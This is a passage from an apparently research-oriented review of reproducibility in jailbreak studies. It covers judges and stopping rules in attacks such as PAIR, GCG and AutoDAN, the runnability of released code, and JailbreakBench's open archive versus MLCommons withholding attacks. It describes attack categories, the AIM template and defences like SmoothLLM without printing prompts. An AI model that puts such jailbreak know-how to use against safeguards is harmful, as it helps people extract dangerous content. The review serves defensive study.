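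*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses a fast scorer to steer the attack and determine when it stops, then a panel of five other models to review each apparent success. A success counts only if at least four of the five agree. The panel reviews only what the scorer has flagged, so it can reject false successes but can't find successes the scorer missed. Agreement among judges also doesn't prove that they are accurate, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some requests on which judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with people.

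Nguyen and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3-30B, to write the persuasive prompts, judge PAIR's rounds and give the final verdicts under the StrongREJECT criteria. Persuasive prompts ranked first under those criteria, possibly because the same model wrote the prompts and judged the results. PAIR ranked sixth of eight, so sharing a model with the final judge doesn't guarantee a high score.

Replicators may also adopt an attack's judge along with its code without noticing. *TRAP* (2026) examined the judges in the official code of several attacks and found that AutoDAN's is a rule based on refusal keywords. If the code also uses that rule to decide when to stop, the search can end on a useless answer, and replacing only the final judge won't prevent this.

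In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) varied the two roles separately in tests of four attacks, including PAIR. Their judges were two versions of Llama Guard, which can give different verdicts on the same response when run at a temperature above zero. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one cut the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, with PAIR's falling from 96% to 80%. At a temperature of zero, the requirement made no difference because the judge repeated its first verdict, whether or not it was correct.

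Monteuuis and colleagues then applied a similar requirement during the search, accepting a prompt only after it had passed ten times. The final ASR under the ten-verdict rule rose by 12 to 30 points. The stricter stopping rule therefore produced more reliable prompts, but each accepted prompt needed at least ten target responses instead of one. The test set was very small, with just ten prompts in at least some of the tests, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

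In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, an attack that makes many small random changes to a request, had the highest attack success rate (ASR). It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its apparent successes that people confirmed. They recommend collecting several apparent successes per request instead of stopping at the first.

Saved search histories let researchers study budgets and stopping rules without rerunning the attack. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) compares attacks after 5, 10, 20 and 40 target responses by looking up which candidate each would have returned at that point. For its own attack, it ran the search until a candidate scored 0.9, then worked out where lower thresholds would have stopped it. This method only works for thresholds lower than the one used in the search, because a search that stopped at 0.5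 has no record of later candidates.

### Measurement and description

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that standardising experiments isn't enough, since two attacks can share the same requests, target and judge and still produce misleading ASRs if the judge makes different errors on each. A fuller description wouldn't solve this problem. Another team could probably replicate the 96% for low-resource languages if they had the list of refusal phrases and the attack's settings, but the rate would still show only that the responses lacked those phrases.

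Chouldechova and colleagues are right to put valid measurement first for claims about which attack is stronger or which model is safer. But checking validity also requires a clear description of what was done. They could criticise the comparison with GCG because the paper that made it stated that one attack got 392 responses and the other got one. The same check is difficult when a paper defines ASR ambiguously. They add that researchers often can't correct a flawed comparison afterwards without very detailed logs, and they had to run new experiments themselves.

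Even with a valid judge for the final results, a replicator needs to know which judge steered the original search. If that judge was poor, the replicator still needs it to repeat the search, and a better one to measure the results. Using a better judge for both may produce a more useful attack and a more accurate ASR, but it no longer tests the original method.

If a paper leaves out the attempt budget, the stopping rule or the judge, readers can't rebuild the search or interpret the attack success rate (ASR). Leaving out the mutation rate does less harm, because readers can still understand what the ASR means even though the method is hard to replicate.

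## Relying on released code

Released code can replace a written specification only if it is public, runs, does what the paper says, and still works when someone needs it. The paper can then describe the method conceptually and leave details such as the tie-breaking rule to the repository. Fang and colleagues' results give some support for relying on code this way, because their agents' programs had higher success rates when the agents could read the official code.

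### Why descriptions stay broad

Authors seldom explain what they leave out. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ten years of machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences and found 269 whose data were unavailable, of which 243 included no explanation. Some jailbreak researchers withhold details to prevent misuse, but omissions can also be unintended. The evidence is stronger for some causes than for others.

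The best documented cause is the habit of treating code as the real specification. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) defends this habit, arguing that a complete main text would be cluttered with conceptually unimportant details that the code can record instead. In *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, Raff and Farris (2022) object that released code brings a paper citations and users while letting its authors leave the details out of the text. Neither paper surveys the literature, so they document the attitude but not how many papers it affects.

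Page limits are a plausible reason that papers leave out details, but there is little direct evidence for this. López-Ibáñez and colleagues blamed page limits, and Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), say that a precise account of an experiment is often longer than a paper can be. Neither group measured what authors cut. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement 255 papers and found no significant relationship between success and either a paper's length or the presence of an appendix. If space were the main obstacle, longer papers and papers with appendices should have been easier to reproduce, although authors may use extra pages for more results.

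Gundersen and colleagues also suspect that researchers can't always tell which details matter. This seems likely for a setting that never changed during a project, because the researchers had no reason to think about it.

Prompts may be another cause of omissions in jailbreak papers. Fang and colleagues found that prompts contain much of the logic of many attacks, so an author who summarises a two-page prompt in one sentence may leave out part of the method while believing the description is complete. The importance of prompts is documented, but this explanation for why authors omit them is only plausible.

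Descriptions may also stay vague because reviewers seldom run the code or try to build the method. Raff and Farris worry that reviewers who do run the code may see that it works and never check whether it performs the method in the paper. There is no count of how often either problem occurs, but it is documented that the committees that test code at security conferences work separately from the reviewers who decide whether to accept a paper.

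### How much code is public, and how much of it runs

The closest evidence for jailbreak research comes from *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which collected papers from the two years after ChatGPT's release on jailbreaks, hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Of the 382 papers that did not introduce a safety benchmark, 246 were about jailbreaks. Only 44% of the 382 had an official public repository. The directory that Chu and colleagues searched may have missed some repositories, but a reader looking for code to fill a gap in a paper's description would often have found none.

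Chu and colleagues tried to run code from benchmark repositories, not attack repositories. Two researchers independently followed each repository's instructions, with up to four hours for setup and debugging, and the better result counted. In the study, 39% of the repositories ran without modification and 16% had flawless installation guides.

These percentages are shares of all 31 papers, four of which had no public repository. Of the 27 public repositories, 12 ran as released, nine ran after changes, three did not run, and three contained no code to test. Half of the 24 repositories with code therefore ran unmodified, and 21 ran with or without changes. Of the nine repositories for jailbreak benchmarks, eight ran, four of them without changes.

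That is better than the headline figure suggests, but the test was lenient because a repository passed if its example scripts ran, whether or not they reproduced the paper's results. Even the repositories that passed took about two hours on average to debug and run. The most common problems were mismatched library versions and file paths that didn't exist on the user's machine. Chu and colleagues point out that users may repair the code in different ways, so two papers that name the same benchmark may have run different tests.

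Attack repositories may well be worse than benchmark repositories, because benchmark authors expect other people to run their code. 87% of the benchmark papers had a public repository, about twice the share of the other papers, and benchmark authors updated their repositories more often.

Chu and colleagues then studied which benchmarks other researchers adopt, using citations per day as a proxy. Citations rose with the prominence of a benchmark's most cited author, with a correlation of 0.71. Papers with runnable code had more citations than papers with no accessible code, but papers whose code needed repairs had no significant advantage. Automated scores for coding standards and maintainability had no significant correlation with citations. With so few benchmarks, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, and none of these findings establishes cause. Still, they give a replicator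 no reason to treat a repository's popularity as a sign of careful code.

Older studies of security research found much lower rates of working code, partly because the testers allowed less time. Olszewski and colleagues' 2023 study covers 744 papers from 2013 to 2022. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (2025), by many of the same researchers, covers 2,009 papers from four smaller conferences.

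| Papers studied | With public code or other artifacts | Share of these that ran | Time for debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744 on machine-learning security, 2013–2022 | 298 (40%) | 44% | 1 hour |
| 2,009 at applied security conferences, 2013–2023 | 579 (29%) | 35% | 1 hour |
| 31 on language-model safety benchmarks, 2022–2024 | 24 (77%) | 88% | 4 hours |

Even code that runs may not reproduce the paper's results. In the 2023 study, only 20% of the artifacts (about 8% of all 744 papers) ran and came within 5% of the published result. Others ran but lacked a needed setting or produced no output that a reader could compare with the paper. One program printed only "DONE!". In the 2025 study, 3.9% of all papers had artifacts that ran and were designed to output the paper's results.

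The 2023 study also checked the text of the papers and found that 267 did not describe their hyperparameters (the settings that researchers choose before training a model) and another 165 described them only partly. Since 446 papers had no public code, at least 134 must have had neither a full description nor public code. Those papers cannot be defended on the grounds that the code contains the details.

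Over the decade these figures cover, the share of papers with artifacts at the applied conferences rose from 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023, and the share with artifacts that ran rose from 1% to 21%.

### Artifact evaluation

Many computer-science conferences now have artifact evaluation committees, volunteers who test the code and data behind accepted papers. Authors choose whether to submit their artifacts. The committee follows the authors' instructions and awards badges, typically one if the artifacts are available, another if they work, and a third if the committee reproduced the paper's main results. Olszewski and colleagues note that the committees don't interact with the paper's reviewers or influence publication. A committee can therefore get authors to repair a script but can't make them rewrite a vague methods section.

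It is hard to establish whether committees increase the amount of working code. The 2023 study compared the availability of code before and after 2020, when the first of its four conferences introduced a committee, and found no statistically significant difference ($p = 0.068$). But the other three conferences had no committee during the period studied, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect at the one that did.

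The 2025 study offers a better comparison between two conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, that both introduced committees in 2017. At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts were an estimated 7 to 54 percentage points more likely to run than unevaluated ones. At WiSec, the estimate ranged from 18 points less likely to 27 points more likely, which is too wide to show an effect in either direction.

The procedures also differed. ACSAC's evaluators spent a month reporting problems to the authors, who could fix them and resubmit, while WiSec's evaluators tested each submission and told the authors the result. The back-and-forth may explain ACSAC's better outcome, but the choice to submit may also explain it, because authors with well-prepared code have more reason to volunteer for a test.

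Badges also lose value as evidence over time. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tested 97 artifacts from two conferences, some from 2020 and some from a recent year. Independent evaluators had already used each artifact to reproduce its paper's key results. Mirkovic and colleagues worked from the published documentation without contacting the artifacts' authors, generally spending up to an hour on each artifact, and got 43 of the 97 (44%) to run.

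Of the 54 artifacts that failed, about 12 were missing or incomplete, 23 needed hardware or software that the researchers didn't assume most people would have, and 19 did not run within the hour. The success rate was 69% among the 62 artifacts that an ordinary researcher could try, so the overall rate of 44% reflects scarce resources as well as broken code. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) reports that only 23 of the artifacts took less than ten minutes of active work, and that three that had passed evaluation were unusable four months later.

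Mirkovic and Balenson propose "living artifacts", which other researchers would keep updating while the published version is preserved. This would suit a developer who wants a working attack. An evaluator who compares models over time would still have to record which version they ran, because an update that repairs an attack can also change it.

Artifact evaluation by committees is also slow, depends on expert volunteers and can't keep up with the growing number of submissions, according to Heye, Kindermann and colleagues in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026). They built a language-model agent to install and run artifacts, and it succeeded on 28% of those that people had managed to run. They also warn that rerunning an experiment often doesn't reveal flaws in its design. In a jailbreak paper, one such flaw would be a judge that counts useless answers as successful jailbreaks.

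### What predicts a successful replication

Raff tried to replicate 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He wrote every implementation himself and excluded any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding. He counted a paper as replicated if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims with his own code, and 162 papers (63.5%) met that standard. He then tested whether 26 features of the papers were associated with successful replication.

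Papers that specified their hyperparameters were replicated more often, and so were papers that were easy to read. Readability had the strongest relationship with replication, but that result is partly circular. Raff graded readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he could write the program, and a paper with missing steps will need more readings.

In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Raff reports that papers with detailed pseudocode, a program-like outline of a method, were reproduced about as often as papers with none. Papers that gave a short list of steps and sent the reader to other sections for the details were reproduced less often. A methods section that gives a numbered list such as "initialise, mutate, score, select" has the same form.

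Raff emailed 50 authors with questions about their methods. He replicated 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. The replies may not explain the whole difference, because authors who answer email may also write clearer papers. Even so, at least some papers seem to have lacked only a few details needed for replication.

Raff found no significant relationship between whether a paper's code had been released and whether the paper could be replicated ($p = 0.213$). He didn't use the released code, so this tests whether papers with code are also more likely to be replicable from their text alone. A link to a repository is therefore weak evidence that the text is complete.

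Gundersen and colleagues seem to have found that AI papers were easier to reproduce when their code was public. They selected 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, excluded eight that needed unavailable data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the rest. They obtained at least some of the published results for six of the seven papers with public code and data, but for only five of the 15 with public data alone.

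Gundersen and colleagues ran the released code when they could, so they mostly tested reproduction, while Raff tested replication. Code can make a result much easier to obtain again without improving the description of the method. Seven papers are also too few for a reliable estimate, and authors who share everything may differ from other authors in other ways.

Gundersen and colleagues recorded ambiguous descriptions of a method, an experiment or an implementation 24 times, and 12 of the 22 papers described the implementation ambiguously. When readable code was available, poor documentation or missing parts did not prevent success. Unlike Raff, they found no clear link between missing hyperparameters and failure. With only 22 papers, they might have missed a link, and where code was available, it may have supplied the missing values.

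Problems with data were more damaging. Five papers named a dataset that didn't match the version available online, and four didn't explain how they had split the data for training and testing. Every attempt with either problem failed. The jailbreak equivalent is a paper that reports an ASR on "50 requests from AdvBench" without listing the 50. Even with the attack's complete code, a replicator who draws a different 50 can get a different rate.

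### Errors that rerunning repeats

Rerunning a program repeats any mistakes in it. *Sustainable computational science* (2017) makes this point about earlier surveys of research code, which counted the programs that ran but did not check whether they did what the papers said. Olszewski and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their 2023 study.

Raff and Farris give the example of word2vec, a widely used method from 2013 for representing words as lists of numbers. Its released code performs different steps from those its paper describes, and nobody documented this publicly for six years. Researchers had studied the method closely, but they used the original code or translated it into other programming languages, and so copied the undocumented steps. Someone working only from the paper would have built a different algorithm, and mismatched results would have given them a reason to look for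 the cause.

The code for a jailbreak attack could hide an error in the same way. Suppose it saves an empty response whenever a query fails, and its keyword judge counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success. On 50 requests, the attack gets 30 harmful answers, ten refusals and ten failed queries. The code reports an ASR of 80%, and anyone who reruns it under the same conditions will get about 80% too. A replicator who builds the attack from the paper and counts failed queries as failed attacks will get 60%.

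A gap between the original and replicated results shows that the two programs differ, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. Raff and Farris cite work from the 1990s in which independent implementations of the same algorithm, given identical inputs, agreed to only one significant figure. The replicator's program can also contain mistakes. The original code is most useful in this situation, and *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* recommends that a replicator who gets a different result consult it to find where the two programs diverge.

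A replicator who reads the code before building the attack is likely to copy its errors along with its defaults. Fang and colleagues' agents could have copied undocumented steps this way, except in the versions they built from text alone.

Raff and Farris argue that the field might have been better off if the word2vec code had never been released. Without code, they say, a method spreads only if others can rebuild it, and failed attempts put pressure on its authors to correct the paper. They present this as opinion and admit they don't know how to test it.

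The mechanism Raff and Farris describe depends on people reporting their failures. A researcher who can't rebuild an old attack may blame their own programming, or may use the weak version as a baseline and report that a new attack beats it. Either way, the gap in the original paper goes unreported. The argument is more convincing as a reason to build an independent implementation in addition to releasing code. Raff and Farris also cite research showing that reading code takes a different kind of mental work from reading prose, which is a fair reply to the claim that the repository contains all the details.

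### When a hosted model changes

Unlike most research code, jailbreak code often depends on models that run on a company's servers and can't be included in the repository. In a search attack, the target, the model that rewrites candidates and the judge may all be hosted, so the provider controls parts of the method.

The mildest problem is a change in the software that connects a program to the model. Chu and colleagues give the example of version 1.0 of OpenAI's Python library, which broke programs that didn't specify an older version. Such a program stops with an error, and the user can usually see what needs fixing.

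Fixing the code can't restore a model that its provider has retired. If that model was the target, nobody can check the original ASR any longer, and a run against its successor tests whether the attack transfers to a new model. If the retired model wrote the candidate prompts, the search will try different prompts even if the target is unchanged. If it was the judge, replacing it changes the measurement and may change when the search stops.

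A silent update is harder to detect because the code keeps running. Suppose a paper reports an ASR of 60%, and the same program gives 35% a year later. The target may have become better at refusing, the judge may have become stricter, or the rewriting model may now decline to write some of the prompts. If the authors saved their original responses, a replicator can rescore them with the current judge. A rate near 60% would mostly rule out the judge as the cause, but the replicator would still have to determine whether the target or the rewriting model was responsible for the drop.

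Chu and colleagues found no systematic difference in runnability between benchmarks that call hosted models and those that use downloaded ones. This is mildly reassuring about broken code, but it doesn't rule out unannounced updates to hosted models, because a program that runs and returns a different rate still counts as runnable. A downloaded model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, stay the same unless the user replaces them. Gundersen and colleagues worry that results on closed models could be almost impossible to reproduce independently, because outsiders can't examine the model to find what caused an effect.

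When a jailbreak method depends on a model that has been retired, a written specification makes it easier to judge a substitute. For example, if a paper says that the model that rewrites requests had to produce five paraphrases that kept the request's meaning, a replicator can check whether a replacement does that. If the repository contains only the old model's name and a prompt, the replicator can swap in a new name and get the program running again without knowing whether it still rewrites requests in the same way.

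## Open records and withheld attacks

Some jailbreak researchers withhold details because a description precise enough for a colleague to replicate an attack also helps people who want to misuse it. The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, which reached version 1.0 in October 2026, shares its attacks only with authorised reviewers. JailbreakBench, released in 2024, instead publishes the prompts that got past each model.

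### What JailbreakBench archives

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reports that many jailbreak results couldn't be reproduced because researchers withheld their prompts, used closed code or attacked commercial models that kept changing. Websites where people shared jailbreak prompts had also gone offline. To address this, the paper introduced a public archive where submitters upload the prompts that worked, along with the target's responses, the judge's verdicts and the attack's settings, for anyone to download.

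The benchmark standardises the evaluation around those prompts. It supplies 100 harmful requests, the targets' system prompts and a judge. It sets the temperature to zero and by default limits each response to 150 tokens (words or parts of words). It doesn't standardise the attacks, because Chao and colleagues expect them to vary with the defence. Submitters list whichever settings they consider relevant.

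### One record, field by field

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on JailbreakBench, prints the summary record for PAIR's attack on Vicuna-13B. These are its main fields:

| Field | Value | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.82 | The rate is a share of all 100 requests |
| Jailbreaks found | 82 | The attack failed on 18 requests |
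| Prompts submitted | 82 | The archive has no prompts for the failures |
| Total queries | 4,920 | 60 per success, or 49 per request |
| Prompt tokens | 623,076 | About 127 per query |
| Response tokens | 597,804 | About 122 per query, not far below the limit of 150 |
| Evaluation date | 6 March 2024 | Which version of a hosted model was probably in use |
| Provider | litellm | The target ran on a remote server |
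| Method parameters | Not printed | Nothing |

Anyone who downloads Vicuna can check the successes by sending it the same 82 stored prompts and comparing the responses. At a temperature of zero, the only randomness on a local machine comes from the hardware, and Chao and colleagues say this randomness is usually negligible. The provider field names LiteLLM, which is software for calling hosted models, so it doesn't identify the company that hosts them. The choice of host probably makes little difference, since running models through one hosting company, Together AI, instead of locally changed success rates by at most 1 to 3 points.

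A reader can also apply a different judge to the 82 saved responses, but not to the 18 failures. In Robey's example submission, the entry for a request is empty if the attack failed on it. If the judge missed a real success during the search, the prompt and the response are both lost. This could matter a lot because one passage in the thesis names Llama Guard as the benchmark's judge, and Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful responses in a set of 300 labelled by experts.

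The query count is harder to interpret because the record doesn't define it. PAIR is limited to 90 queries per request, so the 18 failures could account for up to 1,620 of the 4,920 queries, or for none if the total covers only successes. The leaderboard pictured in *JailbreakBench* seems to divide all queries, including those spent on failures, by the number of successes. It lists 2,205 "average queries" for PAIR against a defended Llama 2-7B, which is too high to be an average per request. A total of 8,820 queries with four successes would average 2,205 per success and 88 per request, and 88 is the figure that the main results give for undefended Llama 2.

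Even a single success can have two query counts. The record for one phishing request lists 30 queries in total but only five "queries to jailbreak". This would make sense if PAIR's 30 streams each sent a first prompt and the fifth one worked. Whether the attack took five queries or 30 depends on whether the program could have stopped after the fifth.

The main results also give PAIR a success rate of 69% on Vicuna instead of 82%, with 34 queries per request. One likely reason is a change of judge. The record has no separate field for the judge, and Robey's example of PAIR's method parameters lists it as "jailbreakbench", meaning whichever judge the benchmark was using. For the main results, that was Llama-3-70B, which Meta released in April 2024, a month after the date on the record. Rescoring the archived responses with a new judge can only lower the rate, because the archive contains nothing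 that the old judge rejected. But the query count also changed, which suggests that the researchers ran the attack again or changed how they counted queries.

The record is good for reproducing a result, but anyone who wants to replicate the method still needs the PAIR paper or its code. The example parameters cover the attacking model, the target, the numbers of rounds and streams, the judge and two limits on response length. They omit the attacking model's instructions and temperature, and how the program divides its templates among the streams.

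### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* comes from MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, with contributors from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Qualcomm and several universities. It tests eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories such as violent crime and privacy. The models received the requests first unaltered and then transformed by jailbreak attacks, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

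Results varied widely around that average. The three smaller models produced about 21 points more unsafe responses under attack, while three of the five larger ones produced fewer. MLCommons implemented 12 attacks but reports results for 11, because its judge had a problem with the other one.

The two benchmarks make very different material public:

| Material | JailbreakBench | MLCommons v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
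| Names of the attacks | Public | Withheld, apart from broad categories |
| Attack prompts and responses | Public for successes | Withheld |
| Attack settings | Public if the submitter lists them | Withheld |
| Attack code | Not part of the record | Withheld |
| Judge | Model and instructions public | Stages, scoring rules and error rates public; models and instructions withheld |
| Results | Public for each attack and model | Overall result for each model; averages across models for each hazard and attack category |

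In version 1.0, MLCommons also names the models it tested and explains how it chose them. It had removed the models' names from the results of the previous release, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

MLCommons withholds some results because they are too imprecise, apart from any concern about misuse. A member organisation proposed that it publish a model's results for a particular hazard only with a margin of error. MLCommons accepted this condition but can't yet meet it. Each hazard has 24 unaltered requests, so one response changes a model's baseline by about 4 percentage points, and the judge's errors add uncertainty that MLCommons can't yet quantify.

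MLCommons keeps the full evidence, including prompts, responses, human labels and scores, for "authorized auditors and researchers". So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* doesn't name the organisation, report what it found, or explain how a researcher becomes authorised. Working-group members and outside experts saw preliminary results and the disclosure plan, and child-safety experts in Europe and North America reviewed the approach to child sexual exploitation.

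At least readers of the benchmark know which details are missing and why. When a methods section is vague, they often can't tell whether the authors withheld a step or forgot it.

### Publication can't be undone

MLCommons treats every decision to publish as irreversible, and weighs the worst realistic harm instead of the typical harm. For each hazard, it considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether the content has a lawful use, who might act on it, and whether those people lack information or materials. It is most cautious about indiscriminate weapons, where specialised knowledge is a barrier and the worst outcomes are catastrophic. For that hazard, it doesn't expect to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models.

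The severity of a hazard can be a reason to publish more results. Child-safety experts advised that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, so MLCommons expects to publish them in future releases.

An obvious objection to keeping a benchmark's list of attacks secret is that the attacks are already public, and secrecy can't change that. MLCommons took all of its attacks from academic research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Chao and colleagues had already defended their archive on similar grounds: the code for most jailbreak attacks was public, and most of the information the attacks are meant to elicit could be found with a search engine.

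But a benchmark adds information that its sources lack. MLCommons tried a range of documented configurations for each attack on about 15 development prompts and three models, then kept those with the highest success rates. Publishing the results would save an attacker from repeating that work and show which of many old techniques still work on current models. The fact that the attacks are already public is therefore a better argument for naming them than for releasing the tuned configurations.

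The comparison with search engines also has limits, because it works only for facts that someone has already written down. A jailbroken model may be able to compose a phishing email for a particular victim, which a search engine can't do.

### Models that nobody can patch

A company that hosts its own model can update it in response to a published attack. This may have happened after JailbreakBench's release, when GCG's success rate against GPT models fell to about 5%. Chao and colleagues attribute the drop to safety patches. Nobody can update every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and all eight models in the MLCommons benchmark have open weights. An attack developed on one model may also work on others. GCG's prompts for Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests when Chao and colleagues sent them to GPT-3.5.

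Secrecy doesn't fix those downloaded copies either. A company that runs one can put a filter in front of it, but needs examples of attacks to test the filter. Someone with the right skills can remove an open-weight model's safety training, as the developers of Dolphin did, and then doesn't need a jailbreak. The worry about patching applies mainly to people who use an open-weight model through someone else's service and can't alter it, and to attacks that also work on closed models.

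### Tests that developers can train on

If developers train a model on a benchmark's prompts, the model may learn to refuse those prompts without becoming safer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* cites research that gives most public benchmarks "near-zero longevity" for reasons like this. The problem is hard to diagnose. From the drop in GCG's success rate alone, nobody can tell whether OpenAI made its models resistant to GCG or only to the strings in the archive.

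Chao and colleagues want developers to train on their prompts, which they think is a promising way to make models safer. They worry instead about attacks tuned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so they ban submitters from using the benchmark's judge in their attacks. Because the judge is public, this rule depends largely on submitters' honesty, although the organisers may inspect entries and flag those with many false successes. MLCommons keeps its judge's models and instructions secret so that nobody can tune a system against them.

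A benchmark can publish its attack methods and still test models on prompts they haven't seen. MLCommons already divides the prompts of its ordinary safety benchmark into a public practice set and a private official set. It could do something similar for jailbreaks by publishing the attack procedures and generating new private prompts for each release. A model trained against those procedures would then score better only if it could resist them on new prompts, which would be a real improvement against those attacks.

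MLCommons objects that developers would still focus on the attacks they knew about and neglect the rest. Withholding only a few attacks would address this. The risk that developers will train on the test is therefore a good reason to withhold the test prompts and the judge's instructions, but a weaker reason to withhold the name of every attack.

### Checking the results from outside

The published error rates for MLCommons' judge don't fit the headline result, in which the judge flagged 18.65% of responses as unsafe. In MLCommons' comparison with human labels, the judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and caught 83.6% of unsafe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged 37.9% of the benchmark responses if all of them were safe, and more if any were unsafe.

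The judge must therefore have flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the comparison with people. Perhaps the labelled set contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Outsiders can't resolve the mismatch without the responses. The mismatch affects the main finding because attacks often produce coded or oddly formatted answers. If the judge wrongly flags those more often than ordinary answers, some of the 7.57-point increase is judge error. MLCommons acknowledges that the judge's errors may differ between conditions.

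MLCommons prohibits testing a model that was used to create the attacks. After running the benchmark, the researchers found that they had used Qwen2.5-7B, one of the tested models, to write prompts for one attack and to choose attack configurations. They kept the model in the results, warned that it might look more vulnerable than it is, and calculated that removing the attack wouldn't change its grade. Outsiders know about the overlap only because MLCommons reported it, since the attacks and their helper models are secret.

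Withholding the attacks also hides failed replications. MLCommons says that in some cases it couldn't reproduce the success rates in the original papers. It suggests several causes, including different definitions of success, different judges, newer models and attacks that don't transfer well. But it doesn't identify the attacks or give the size of the gaps. The original authors can't respond, and another researcher struggling to rebuild one of the attacks won't learn that MLCommons had the same trouble.

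The transformation left some prompts invalid or incomplete. MLCommons replaced them with prompts from a different attack in the same category, and an outsider can't determine how many prompts it replaced or which attacks they came from. The published success rate for a category may therefore come from a different mix of attacks than the researchers originally chose.

MLCommons answers these objections with controlled access, which could in principle allow a better check than an open archive does. An auditor with the complete logs could examine failed attacks as well as successful ones, while JailbreakBench's sample record contains only successes. Open records also need someone to check them, as the unexplained difference between 82% and 69% shows. But MLCommons' logs are useful only if someone independent examines them, and the only review of the attacks so far came from a member of the organisation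 that built the benchmark. *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for stronger third-party evaluation and better ways to disclose flaws. By that standard, an audit by an outside group with no stake in the benchmark would be more convincing.

### Testing a defence

Developers can quickly test a defence by resending saved prompts. Chao and colleagues resent the archived prompts to Vicuna protected by SmoothLLM, which makes several randomly altered copies of each prompt and returns an answer consistent with the majority of the results. The success rate of GCG, which uses nonsense strings, fell from 80% to 4%, while that of PAIR, which uses fluent prompts, fell only from 69% to 55%. A filter for improbable text cut GCG's rate to 3% and didn't affect PAIR's.

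MLCommons' results don't allow a test like this. They show that role-play and templates were the most effective category of attack, with an average unsafe rate of 35.7%, so developers know roughly where to look. But developers can't rerun those attacks after making a change to see whether it helped. They could build similar attacks from public papers, but the results wouldn't be comparable with the benchmark's.

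Even an open archive isn't enough for a thorough test. Chao and colleagues point out that resending old prompts gives only a lower bound on the success rate, because a real attacker would adapt to the defence. To test against adapted attacks, a developer has to run the search again with the defence in place. This takes the search procedure as well as the prompts, but JailbreakBench's records don't specify the procedure.

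### How much protection a vague description gives

Authors may describe an attack only in outline to keep it from people without the skill to fill in the rest, but this is less likely to work now that AI agents can implement papers. Fang and colleagues' agents rebuilt attacks in about half an hour on average, some from the text alone. If an attack is short and its prompts appear in the paper, leaving out the code probably gives little protection.

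MLCommons withholds its code, its prompts and the names of the papers that describe its attacks, so an agent couldn't rebuild those attacks from category names alone. But the classification of attacks it used is public. Someone could have agents rebuild many published attacks in a category, try them all on a model and keep the ones that work. This would take computing time and some money, but less expertise than it once did.

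Withholding code still offers some protection for complicated attacks such as GTA, which the agents couldn't rebuild well without it. Deliberately leaving prompts out of a paper may also help.

Vagueness can also hinder replicators more than attackers. Suppose a paper doesn't say how its search selects candidates. An attacker can try three selection rules and keep whichever works best, but a replicator needs the rule used in the original experiment.

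Withholding finished prompts deprives an attacker of something ready to use, but a replicator with a full specification can still generate new prompts and compare the success rates. This suggests specifying the procedure and restricting access to the prompts. However, anyone who can run the procedure can also produce new prompts for other requests and other models. That may be a good reason to restrict the procedure too when an attack is especially effective for requests involving severe hazards.

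### Evidence of misuse

The disagreement depends partly on whether publishing the details of attacks has led to more misuse, which neither benchmark measures. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* says that releasing exact prompts or templates may make misuse easier, and cites three works on disclosure in cybersecurity, none of them specifically about jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues base their case for openness on an argument about what attackers could already find, not on data about what attackers did after the archive opened.

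The closest evidence comes from one template, AIM, which was the most popular prompt on a website for sharing jailbreaks. It succeeded on 90% of JailbreakBench's requests against Vicuna but on none against GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked it because of its popularity. Fang and colleagues' rebuilt version later reached 88% against GPT-4, so any block may have covered only some versions of the model.

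AIM's popularity suggests people pick up shared prompts. It doesn't show that they caused harm with them, and the prompt spread through a website rather than a research paper. Companies that host models could study the question more directly by searching their logs for prompts that resemble a published attack, before and after the paper appeared, and checking what the users were trying to do. These searches would miss anyone who ran an open-weight model privately, the group MLCommons' argument about patching leaves most exposed.

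## Reporting standards and a worked specification

Researchers who study side-channel attacks and fuzzing have audited how well papers in their fields describe experiments. Both fields resemble jailbreak research because small settings that are easy to leave out can change the result. The audits show which details papers tend to omit, and the fuzzing audits also give some idea of whether reporting improved after criticism.

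### Side-channel attacks

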